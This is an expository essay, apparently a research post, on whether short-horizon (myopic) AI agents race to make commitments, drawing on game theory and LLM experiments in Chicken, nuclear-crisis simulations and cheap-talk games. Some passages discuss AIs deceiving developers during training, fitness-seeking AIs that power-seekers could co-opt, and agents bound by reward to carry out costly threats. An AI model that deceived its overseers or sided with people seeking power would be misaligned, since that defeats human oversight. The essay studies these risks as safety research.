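Realistic agents can't plan for every situation in advance, so Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses one act at a time, still judging each by its prior. Such an agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its prior gives the other press less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it presses red. A language model that handles each conversation separately could fail in the same way if it thinks its other copies are unlikely to cooperate.

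Demski and colleagues prove that this second agent doesn't prefer to rewrite itself either, but the proof requires much stronger assumptions. The agent's separate choices must not conflict in the way the button presses can, and it must be able to judge how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this requirement by letting the agent make errors that shrink on average as it learns.

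These results concern agents with coherent priors, and no one has shown that a trained network has one. They also require the agent's present and later choices to be linked to the rest of the world in similar ways. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay questioned this requirement with the example of a person who programs an AI that will still be making decisions a thousand years later. The person's choice is evidence mainly about what other people would do, while the AI's later choice is evidence mainly about other advanced AIs. The person may therefore want to restrict the AI's later choices, even if both are updateless and have the same prior. Demski agreed that a proof would have to rule out such cases by assumption.

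## Whether short-horizon agents have reason to precommit

An agent has reason to restrict its later choices only if it cares about their outcomes. A myopic agent gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon, so it may have no such reason. In the race argument, agents are described as both bullies and cowards, which conflates three acts that a short horizon affects differently: making a commitment, carrying out a threat that has become disadvantageous, and giving in to another agent's commitment.

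### Committing, punishing and giving in

Suppose a commitment lowers an agent's payoff by 2 now and raises it by 1 in every later round. An agent with discount factor δ values a payoff one round away at δ times its present worth, a payoff two rounds away at δ² times, and so on. The later gains are therefore worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 2 only if δ is above 2/3. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 7 overall by committing, and one with a factor of 0.5 loses 1. A fully myopic agent, whose factor is 0, gives the later gains no weight and loses 2.

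Doubt about whether the game will continue has the same effect as impatience, so even a patient agent has little reason to precommit when the game is likely to end soon. If each round has a 70% chance of leading to another, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should weight rewards in the next round by 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and the commitment is no longer worthwhile.

A myopic agent can still have reason to make commitments that bring immediate gains. A driver who throws out the steering wheel and sees the other car swerve a second later benefits within almost any horizon. A short horizon can also make an agent more reckless, because it reduces the weight of delayed losses as well as delayed gains. For example, suppose a commitment brings a gain of 1 now but carries a 20% risk of a war five rounds later, with a loss of 10. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.87 would make the commitment,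 while a more patient agent would turn it down.

Carrying out a threat usually takes more patience. Suppose a driver in Chicken has threatened never to swerve, and the rival drives on anyway. If the driver also drives on, they crash, and the driver gets −10 instead of the 1 it would get by swerving. If the crash would make every later rival swerve, the driver would get 4 instead of 1 in each later round, and crashing would be worth it only with a discount factor above 11/14, or about 0.79. A myopic driver always swerves at this point unless something has already bound it. An AI agent's owner may be able to bind it through its reward. If the agent is rewarded for following instructions, and its instructions are to drive on, it loses no reward by crashing, even though the owner's payoff is 11 lower than if it had swerved.

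An agent does not need to care about the future to give in to a threat. The child in *The Commitment Races problem* stands up to a bully only to protect a reputation, so a child who does not care about next week would give in. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a similar worry about AIs that seek things like reward or deployment. Many of them would be satisfied with so little that other AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily win them over.

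*Partial Agency* points out that a patient agent can drain the resources of one that discounts steeply. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 will promise 1.9 units tomorrow for 1 unit today, and a patient lender can repeat the trade until it has a claim on everything the borrower will earn.

However, a myopic agent gives in to a threat only when refusing would hurt it soon. An agent that counts only this week's outcomes will not give in to a threat of war next year, however credible. A rival that understands the agent's horizon will either threaten an earlier harm or make no threat.

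### Binding oneself against oneself

There is an older argument that short-sighted agents have a special reason to bind themselves. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans how much to consume over time and is free to change the plan later. The person discounts each pleasure according to how far in the future it is. As time passes, the plan that first looked best may no longer do so, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

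Suppose an agent counts the present round in full and every later round at half. Doing a chore would lose it 3 units of utility in round two and gain it 5 in round three. In round one, the agent values the chore at −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so it seems worth doing. In round two, the loss counts in full and the chore is worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, so the agent skips it. An agent that foresees this in round one would give up any amount less than 1 to force its later self to do the chore.

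Strotz used the term "precommitment" for binding one's own future behavior. His examples include Christmas Clubs, savings schemes that paid too little interest to be easily justified by their returns, and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. A person who cannot bind their future behavior can instead choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. He thought people didn't precommit more often because the future is uncertain, which makes it valuable to keep options open.

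Strotz proved that the problem disappears if the person discounts at a constant rate, so that each step into the future reduces a payoff by the same proportion. He called this the harmony case. In the example, an agent that halves the value of a payoff for every round of delay values the chore at −0.25 in round one and −0.5 in round two. It never wants to do the chore and never wants to bind itself. The motive to bind itself therefore comes from a changing discount rate, which even an extremely impatient agent may not have. Reinforcement learning usually discounts at a constant rate, if at all, so it gives a learner no reason of this kind to bind itself.

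Strotz's agent has no rival, so its motive for binding itself differs from the motive in a commitment race. Forcing oneself to do a chore works even if nobody else hears of it, whereas throwing out a steering wheel gains a driver nothing if the other driver doesn't know. An agent can also have either motive without the other. In the harmony case, where preferences don't shift, an agent may still want to throw out the wheel because of how the other driver will respond, and an agent with shifting preferences may bind itself every day without ever entering a race.

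### A patient player among short-sighted ones

A rival's short-sightedness does more to encourage commitment than an agent's own. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) considered one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and cares only about that round, but has seen all the earlier rounds. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is of a type that always plays the strategy it would most like to be committed to. Fudenberg and Levine proved that the long-lived player's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium then has a lower bound, which approaches its Stackelberg payoff as its discount factor approaches 1.

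Chicken shows how the proof works. Driver A faces a new driver every day, and the first newcomer thinks there is a 1% chance that A is the committed type, which always dares. A newcomer dares only if it thinks the chance that A will dare is at most one in twelve. Suppose the first newcomer dares, A dares too, and they crash. The committed type was certain to dare, but the first newcomer had put the chance of A daring at no more than one in twelve. The next newcomer therefore raises the probability that A is the committed type at least twelvefold, to 12% or more. That alone puts the chance that A will dare above one in twelve, so the next driver swerves, and so does everyone after that.

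A therefore needs at most one crash to establish its reputation. If newcomers start out thinking the chance that A is committed is one in a million, A needs at most five. *Reputation*, a set of lecture notes by Manea (2016), shows that in general the number of rounds of disbelief is at most ln μ / ln π, where μ is the initial probability of the committed type and π is the probability of daring above which opponents give way.

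How much this is worth depends on A's patience. If the crashes all come first, A's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted, is as follows:

| A's discount factor | After one crash | After five crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.86 | 3.31 |
| 0.9 | 2.60 | −1.73 |
| 0.5 | −3.00 | −9.56 |

A would get a payoff of 1 by always swerving for drivers who dare. With a discount factor of 0.9, building a reputation gives A more than that if it takes one crash, but not if it takes five. With a factor of 0.99, A gets close to its Stackelberg payoff of 4 in both cases.

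Nothing binds A in this story, and it could swerve on any day. Its record deters newcomers as a commitment would, because each newcomer cares only about its own round and would not accept a crash to teach A a lesson for the benefit of later drivers. The result also requires the small doubt about A's type. Manea notes that if everyone knows A's real payoffs, the folk theorem applies, so even a patient A may do badly.

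When one side is myopic, the other gains from being tough, but this doesn't cause a race. A race requires both sides to care about what a commitment will bring, and the myopic agents are in no hurry to commit because they won't be there to enjoy the benefits. The likely result is a bargain that favors the other side.

The theorem also assumes that opponents can see the record. An AI agent with no memory of earlier conversations can see A's past crashes only if its operator puts them in the prompt or it can look them up. A company that wanted to bully such agents would have to publicise its record, and an operator could protect an agent by withholding that record from it. Fudenberg and Levine add that the result needs modifying when players do not move at the same time, because opponents may not be able to tell strategies apart. For instance, a shop cannot earn a reputation for good service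 if customers stay away and never find out how it would have treated them.

### Kinds of myopia in AI

AI safety researchers became interested in myopia because they hoped that an AI that never gives up reward now for reward later would have no motive to deceive its developers during training. They have used "myopia" for several properties, which have different consequences for commitment.

| Kind of myopia | What the agent counts | Does it commit to influence a rival? | Does it give in to a commitment? |
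|---|---|---|---|
| Within a step | The reward for its current output | Only if the rival responds before that reward is settled | Yes, if refusing lowers that reward |
| Within an episode | All rewards until the current task ends | Yes, if the rival responds before the task ends | Yes, if the harm would come before the task ends |
| Indifference to effects through other agents | Its effects on the world, except those that work by changing others' decisions | No | Yes |

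A single step or episode can cover any length of time. If a model's only output is a program that will bargain on its owner's behalf, and its reward is whatever the program wins, the whole negotiation falls within one step, and the model would have good reason to submit a program that never lowers its demands. If one episode covers a three-week negotiation over a lease, an agent that ignores everything after the episode can still gain by committing on the first day. Companies also have good reason to train agents on long tasks, since they want help with goals such as next year's profits.

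Only the third kind removes the motive to race entirely, because a commitment works by changing what the rival decides. An agent that ignores such effects treats the rival's choice as fixed. It would still swerve for a driver who had thrown out the steering wheel, and it could still crash if it wrongly thought the other driver was likely to swerve. But it would be a poor negotiator, since an ordinary offer also works by changing the other side's decision. Developers who wanted a useful bargaining agent would be unlikely to build one like this.

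*Open Problems with Myopia* uses an imitator as its standard example. At each moment, this agent tries to do what a human would do, and it never imitates badly now to make later imitation easier. It has no motive of its own to race, but it will hurry to commit whenever it expects that a human in its place would.

The same post describes ways in which an agent with a short horizon may act as though it had a long one. In its example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 now and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. A myopic agent should press the button, unless it thinks that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. In that case, if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with −9, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained and it gets 0. So it refrains, even though it doesn't care about its successor.

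The argument also applies to threats. Suppose carrying out a threat costs the agent 2 today and leaves tomorrow's agent a reputation worth 3. A myopic causal agent will back down. A myopic evidential agent treats its choice as evidence of what its predecessor did, so it expects a net gain of 1 from carrying out the threat. It loses this reason if it can already see the reputation it inherited, but an updateless agent may keep it. A short horizon therefore safeguards against costly threats only when combined with the right decision theory.

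*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent could not precommit, would defect against its own copies, and would never turn itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory has some of these properties, but an agent using it could still turn itself into a different kind of agent. The post also distinguishes training that rewards only short-term results from an agent that thinks only about short-term results. Such training may produce such an agent but does not guarantee it.

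### Telling a model how long the game will last

The most direct test would be to offer language models a one-sided commitment that requires giving up some payoff, and vary how long they have to benefit from it. Nobody has run this test yet. Several experiments have varied the horizon in other games, and the results differ considerably between games and models.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the largest effect. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for an agent is attacking a peaceful rival, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game could last up to ten rounds. When the agents were told only that the number of rounds was unknown, 65% of games ended in war. When they were told there were exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war. For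 Anthropic's Sonnet, the number of games ending in war rose from 0 out of 20 to 20 out of 20.

Of these 80 wars, 60 began in the first round and only one in the tenth. Some agents wrote out the textbook argument that attacking is best in round ten, so peace in round nine earns nothing later, and so on back to round one. This shows that models can reason about a horizon ten rounds away, though the argument is so well known that they may have recalled it rather than worked it out. It doesn't show that they race to commit, because attacking in this game protects the attacker from the worst outcome, whereas in Chicken the worst outcome occurs when both players dare.

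When the game's length was unknown and agents could message each other, war broke out in 42.5% of games. One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round ahead. The rule was not binding, but it was an attempt to remove the advantage of striking first rather than race to use it.

Models that don't know when a game will end often behave as if it will continue. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had models play a Prisoner's Dilemma with messages for 15 rounds without telling them the length. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round.

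The horizon mattered much less in *Coopshift*, where Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) showed small open-weight models identical records of past play. They told the models either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another, in which others would see their choice. In a game about a shared resource, the prospect of another round raised the rate of restraint from 44% to 59%. In the Chicken-like Volunteer's Dilemma, willingness to volunteer rose only from 78% to 81%. In a public goods game, contributions hardly changed, at 74% in a final round and 73% otherwise. Keeping the money always pays more in a final round, so these models were not simply maximising their payoff over whatever horizon they had.

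The effect also depends on the model. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. Google's Gemini adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even where this was disastrous for them. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini reasoned that it should defect to maximise its short-term points. Yet with the payoffs used, cooperating with an opponent that punishes defection forever is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%. Gemini took the horizon into account but treated it as shorter than it was. (These were small models that have since been superseded.)

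An operator can set an LLM agent's horizon by changing a few words in its prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) prompted some agents to be myopic and others to maximise their total over many rounds. The second group recognised that the game was repeated, but changed their actions very slowly. Agents given neither instruction behaved as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play, which made the outcome unstable. The pattern varied greatly between models. To work out whether such an agent would find a commitment worthwhile, a rival would need to know the agent's prompt.

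The strongest evidence against the idea that short-horizon agents give in readily comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war.

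The models could also choose among eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. Payne found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so the stories may have mattered as much as the time limits. Theory also predicts yielding only when refusing is worse than surrendering, which wasn't clearly the case here, because a player about to lose everything at a deadline may have little to gain from conceding.

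### How far ahead models plan

An agent may care about the distant future and still fail to think that far ahead. To see the point of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, a driver has to consider at least one reply from the other driver. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models use this kind of lookahead in four-in-a-row, a board game in which players try to line up four pieces. The study extracted every sequence of moves considered by each of 14 models whose full reasoning was available.

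On average, a model's deepest line of thought in a turn went 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, compared with 4 to 6 for people in earlier research. The models also hardly used the deeper lines they wrote down. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a model's move from its reasoning. The first took account of all the replies the model had considered, and the second judged each candidate move only by the position immediately after it. The second predicted better for every model they could fit. On turns where only one method was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times. When the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning, removing thoughts about immediate moves affected the choice much more than removing deeper ones.

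In an unfamiliar bargaining game, the written reasoning of a model that chose this way might describe how a rival would respond to a commitment without that prediction affecting the model's choice. In a familiar game such as chicken, the model might not need to look ahead, because its training data includes the claim that throwing out the steering wheel works. The study also left out the leading proprietary models, whose developers publish only summaries of the models' reasoning.

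Agents with short lookahead lose more as tasks get longer. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that the worst-case gap between an agent that looks *k* steps ahead and an ideal planner grows in proportion to task length divided by *k* + 1. For example, an agent that looks only two rounds ahead has no reason to make the commitment that loses 2 now and gains 1 in every later round, because it expects just to break even. In a 30-round task, it would miss a net gain of 27, even if it valued every round equally.

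## Whether limited reasoners recognise a rival's commitment

Limited reasoners can miss a rival's commitment because they observe it unreliably, reason too few steps ahead, or run out of time before predicting what the rival will do.

### When the view is almost perfect

Schelling knew that a commitment works only if the rival can see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a little noise in what the rival sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example numerically. The example can be read as a leading firm choosing whether to expand or hold back, and a follower choosing whether to yield or stand firm. The leader's payoff is listed first.

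| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at once, the leader holds back, because it gets 1 more than by expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower then stands firm, and each gets 4. If the leader instead moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader expands. The follower then yields, because it gets 2 by yielding and 1 by standing firm, and the leader gets 5.

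Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. The leader can then no longer be certain to expand in equilibrium. If it were, the follower would know that any sign of holding back was a mistake and would yield whatever it saw, so the leader would do better to hold back and get 6. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the simultaneous game, in which the follower ignores what it sees and the leader gets 4. An error rate of one in a million would have the same effect.

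Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. In one of these, the leader expands 99% of the time. A follower who sees it expand always yields. A follower who sees it hold back knows that this is equally likely to be a rare real choice or a rare observation error, and yields 49% of the time. The leader then averages 4.99, almost as much as if the follower's view were perfect. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the follower's view is right at least 75% of the time, and that the leader still averages 4.5 at 75%.

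In theory, then, the leader's advantage can survive or vanish. Schlag (2001) analysed the noisy game under many evolutionary and learning rules, and under almost all of them the leader could end up with no advantage. People behaved differently in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), where economics students played a similar game for money. The students met a new partner every round, and followers received a signal that was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time.

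With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders made the commitment move in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, only 3 of 11 leaders made it at the start of a ten-round session, but 9 of 11 did in each of the last three rounds. Across all the noisy sessions, followers who received a signal of the commitment move responded as if it were true in 196 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller concluded that followers mostly treated the signal as the move itself, and that leaders learned to count on this. Leaders kept their advantage because followers did not reason their way to ignoring the signal.

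A similar puzzle arises when looking is accurate but uses resources, as reading a rival's program uses computing time. If the follower already expects the leader to expand, checking wastes those resources. But a leader that knows nobody is checking will hold back. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games committing can lose its value even when checking uses few resources, and that the value returns if players are less than fully rational. The result also depends on whether the follower can choose how precisely to look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover spend resources on a more or less precise look, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

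Commitment is less fragile in Chicken than in Bagwell's example, where the leader has to make a move that it would abandon if the follower couldn't see it. In Chicken, daring is already the best reply to a rival who swerves, so the outcome in which A dares and B swerves remains an equilibrium when observation is noisy. The outcome in which A swerves and B dares also remains an equilibrium. If B is certain that A will swerve, B will dismiss a missing steering wheel as a misperception and dare.

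B should dare after seeing no wheel only if it was already very sure that A would not commit. Suppose that A dares only if it has thrown out its wheel, and that B's view of the wheel is right 99% of the time. With the payoffs used here, B should swerve on seeing no wheel unless it had put the chance of a commitment below about one in 1,090. If its view is right only 90% of the time, the threshold is one in 100. Because a crash is so bad, even weak evidence of a commitment is enough reason to swerve, which also makes drivers easy to bluff. If one rival in 200 really throws out its wheel and B's view is 99% accurate, about two-thirds of B's sightings of a missing wheel will be mistaken, but B should still swerve every time.

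### How many steps ahead

Even with a perfect view, an agent has to work out what its rival will do. A level-k reasoner assumes that others reason exactly one step less deeply than it does and chooses its best reply to that. Level 0 doesn't reason at all, and the usual assumption is that it picks at random. In Chicken the levels then play as follows:

| Level | What it expects of its rival | What it does | Why |
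|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dares half the time | Swerves | Expects 2 instead of −3 |
| 2 | Swerves | Dares | Expects 4 instead of 3 |
| 3 | Dares | Swerves | Expects 1 instead of −10 |
| 4 | Swerves | Dares | Expects 4 instead of 3 |

Two level-2 players crash because each assumes the other is level 1. Neither has committed to anything or considered whether the other has, so a crash between AI agents would not by itself show that they had raced to commit. Further reasoning doesn't reliably prevent crashes, since a level-3 player gives way to a level-2 player but a level-4 player crashes into one.

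The pattern also depends on how level 0 behaves. If an unreasoning driver dares less than one time in twelve, a level-1 driver does best to dare, and the choice at every higher level reverses too. Two agents that each reason one step from the belief that most drivers are careful will therefore both dare and crash.

Now suppose each player can throw out its steering wheel before the game, in full view, and that everyone from level 1 up swerves on seeing this. A level-1 player has no reason to do it, because it thinks its rival moves at random whatever it sees. A level-2 player has no reason to either, because it expects its rival to swerve anyway. Level 3 is the lowest level at which a player expects to gain from committing. A level-3 player expects its rival to dare unless the rival sees it commit, so committing raises its payoff from 1 to 4. But it doesn't expect the rival to commit, so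 it sees no need to hurry. A level-4 player does expect its rival to commit and wants to do so first.

On these assumptions, wanting to commit takes three steps of reasoning and wanting to race takes four. Two level-3 players could still crash without racing if both threw out their steering wheels at the same moment without looking.

### Predicting a rival in time

Agents that can read each other's code may still have to guess what the other will do. Gibbard showed why using ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana, in which two players clap, jump and then each show one foot. He imagined two robots, Amma and Akua, that play this game and can see each other's programs. Amma wants their feet to match and Akua wants to avoid a match, so each would win if she could predict the other in time. They can't both win, so at least one of them is too weak a reasoner to finish the prediction, even with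 all the information in front of her.

Gibbard concluded that no algorithm is ideally powerful, because for every algorithm there is a more powerful one. The argument covers only robots that cannot truly randomise. Such a robot could imitate chance with a fixed calculation, but a strong enough observer could predict the result.

The better predictor wins in ampeh but may lose in Chicken. Suppose each robot tries to simulate the other. Since the other is also simulating her, one of them has to stop early and fall back on a default. Amma has one second of computing time, and her default is to dare. Akua has ten seconds, which is enough to predict that Amma will dare, so she swerves. Akua gets 1 and Amma gets 4. Because Akua responds to Amma's choice, she is in effect the second mover, even though both robots act at the same moment.

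This works for Amma only because her default is bold. If she fell back on swerving, Akua would foresee it, dare and get 4. And if both ran out of time with bold defaults, they would crash. (A robot that simulates its rival to a depth of *k* before using the default is a level-k reasoner, with the default as level 0.)

An agent that cannot respond to a commitment cannot be coerced by one, as Schelling saw with threats. If Amma dares just as often whatever Akua has committed to, Akua gains nothing by committing. But Amma can still do badly if her fixed habit is to swerve, because a rival who knows this can dare without committing first.

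### How deeply language models reason

The best-known measure of reasoning depth is the beauty contest, in which players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, chooses 33, one who expects others to choose 33 chooses 22, and so on towards 0. People's first guesses average around 37, which is less than one full step of this reasoning.

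*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Five of the games measured strategic depth, including two beauty contests and two versions of the centipede game. The models' scores on these five ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 and varied less than their willingness to cooperate. In the beauty contests, the models showed several steps of reasoning. In all three cases where Affonso compared a model with a version that reasons at length before answering, the reasoning version scored higher.

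These scores don't convert into a reasoning level in Chicken, because they combine different games and a model may choose a low number in the beauty contest from memory of the textbook answer. The short lookahead that models showed in four-in-a-row suggests less depth in unfamiliar games, though looking ahead on a board differs from reasoning about a rival's beliefs. Even an exact level would have limited use, since one more step of reasoning changes a driver's choice from swerving to daring.

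### What models do in Chicken by default

The largest set of Chicken results comes from Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 short dilemmas, 379 of which have the structure of Chicken. Each is written from one player's point of view, without naming the game or showing numbers. Fifteen models played both roles in every story, so each model in effect played against itself. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

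| Model | Both swerve | One dares | Crash or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average of all fifteen | 77% | 13% | 10% |

Most of these models swerve, but that doesn't show how far they reason, since level-1 and level-3 reasoners both swerve. The models may not be reasoning about the rival's move. When Cobben and colleagues classified the written reasoning of four models, they found appeals to preventing catastrophe more often in Chicken than in any other game. Daring doesn't show that a model misunderstands the game, either. In a separate test, Qwen3 8B picked the right type of game 75% of the time and Grok 91%.

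The stories strongly affected how some models played. When Cobben and colleagues replaced them with a bare table of payoffs, the share of Chicken games that reached the highest total payoff rose from 54% to 92% for Grok and fell from 71% to 24% for Llama 3.2 3B. A rival that knew only which model it was facing could therefore badly misjudge how that model plays by default.

A rival that had a copy of the model and the exact prompt would do much better. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of 278 stories from all the games. On average, the most common outcome for a story came up in 92% of the runs, so the models' moves were fairly predictable even though models choose their words partly at random.

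Affonso's models were also cautious. Twenty of the 25 took the risky option in fewer than 9% of rounds of Chicken. Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme outputs, although the study did not test this. Such caution makes commitment less necessary for a rival. If a driver dares 5% of the time, which is below the one-in-twelve threshold, a rival does best to dare even without committing first.

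The same is true of demands. In one of Affonso's games, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 on average. Two agents at the upper end of that range would leave 18 tokens unclaimed, and a rival that knew this could demand 59 without binding itself. When the smaller models in the study played each other, their demands clustered between 32 and 51, so most pairs would have totalled 100 or less.

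Modest bargaining was not associated with cooperation in other games, where cooperation rates changed sharply between model generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A rival that has studied one version therefore cannot assume the next will behave the same way.

Models also differ in how much they respond to a rival's actions. Across Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. For GPT-5 Nano the figures were 2.1% and 1.0%, so the opponent's behaviour made almost no difference. Claude plainly responds to a rival's behaviour, but it responds to toughness by being tough itself. That is sensible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where it limits the loss, but in Chicken it would lead Claude to crash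 into a rival that had irrevocably committed to driving straight.

### Telling a model that its rival is bound

Cobben and colleagues came closer to testing commitment itself. They added a sentence or two to each story and gave the altered stories to six models. In one version, the other party had signed a binding legal agreement to take a particular action. In another, it had only sent a message saying that it intended to. The action was the other party's part in the outcome that was best for the two players jointly, which in Chicken normally means swerving.

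Mutual crashes in Chicken rose from 6% of games to 26% with the message and to 38% with the contract. Many models often drove straight when told that the rival would swerve, although they seldom did so when they had to guess the rival's move. Driving straight against a rival that swerves scores 4 instead of 3, and it is what a level-2 player does.

Each player was told that the other was bound to swerve, but both were free to choose, so the crashes don't show that binding contracts are dangerous in themselves. If the rival really had been bound, the model could have dared safely, and only the rival would have been worse off.

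The contract had a larger effect than the message, which suggests that the models' behaviour depended partly on whether a promise was binding. But other differences in wording may have contributed. For example, the message appealed to the sender's organisational values.

Other additions told the model about its own move. A respected mediator advised it to take the action, or it faced a penalty for not doing so, or the other party offered to pay it. The mediator worked best, raising the share of jointly best outcomes across all six types of game by 31 percentage points, compared with 3 points for contracts. But a model can follow a mediator's advice without thinking about its rival. Chicken separates the two explanations because the best reply to a rival's move is the opposite move:

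| What the added text says | A model that follows the cue | A model that responds to its situation |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is bound by contract to swerve | Swerves | Dares |
| The rival says that it intends to swerve | Swerves | Dares |
| A mediator recommends that you swerve | Swerves | Has learned nothing certain about the rival |
| You will pay a penalty unless you swerve | Swerves | Swerves if the penalty is large enough |
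| The rival will pay you to swerve | Swerves | Swerves if the payment is large enough |

Only the additions in the first two rows can show that a model has noticed what its rival is going to do, and crashes became more common with both. They could not show this in a game where the players want to match each other, because copying the rival's move is also the best reply to it.

No version of the game had a rival that was bound to dare, the case that matters for commitment races. Many models would probably swerve for such a rival, since they adjusted to what they learned about the other side. Testing this on GPT-5.2 would reveal little, because it nearly always swerves. A useful test would need a model that often dares, such as Qwen3 8B, or a crash mild enough that the other models would sometimes dare. It would also need a control group of models that read that some unrelated driver was bound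 to dare. If the control group swerved just as often, the alarming words would explain the result better than the rival's commitment.

### Messages that bind nobody

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used similar controls to study non-binding messages. Four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each played ten-round matches against copies of themselves. One of the four games was Snowdrift, which ranks its outcomes in the same order as Chicken but has a mild crash. If one player dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, they crash and get 0. In half of the 19,200 matches, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move.

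Without messages, the models changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. Qwen switched most often. In 583 of its 600 Snowdrift matches, both players switched after every round, usually together, so that both swerved in one round and both dared in the next. Their payoff averaged 1.5 a round, compared with the 3 they would have received if both had always swerved.

Many of the crashes may have had nothing to do with the rival. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would fit the pattern. A simple kind of strategic reasoning would fit it too. An agent that gives the best reply to its rival's last move would dare after the rival swerved and swerve after the rival dared, and two such agents would crash every second round. But Qwen showed the same pattern in Harmony, a game where one move is better whatever the rival does, so an agent reasoning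 this way would keep choosing that move.

With messages, switching fell to 18.9% overall, and Qwen's rate in Snowdrift dropped from 99.5% to 12.6%. The agents mostly settled on the cooperative move, and their payoffs rose. To find out why, Lorè and colleagues took recorded matches, changed only the latest message, and calculated the expected rate of switching from the models' probabilities. This table shows the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

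| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Qwen responded to the content of the message, which steadied it 21 points more than unrelated text under the same label did. Unrelated text steadied Falcon just as much as its partner's words did, so the mere presence of text may account for the effect. Playing whole matches with messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points, but the latest message made almost no difference. Granite's steadiness probably built up over several rounds or came from its own earlier messages.

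Even Qwen's result does not show that it recognises a rival's plan. When Lorè and colleagues presented Qwen's own message as the partner's, the reduction was 13.1 points, about the same as for the partner's real message. Their measure also counts only how often an agent changes its move, so an agent that always gives way gets the same score as one that always dares.

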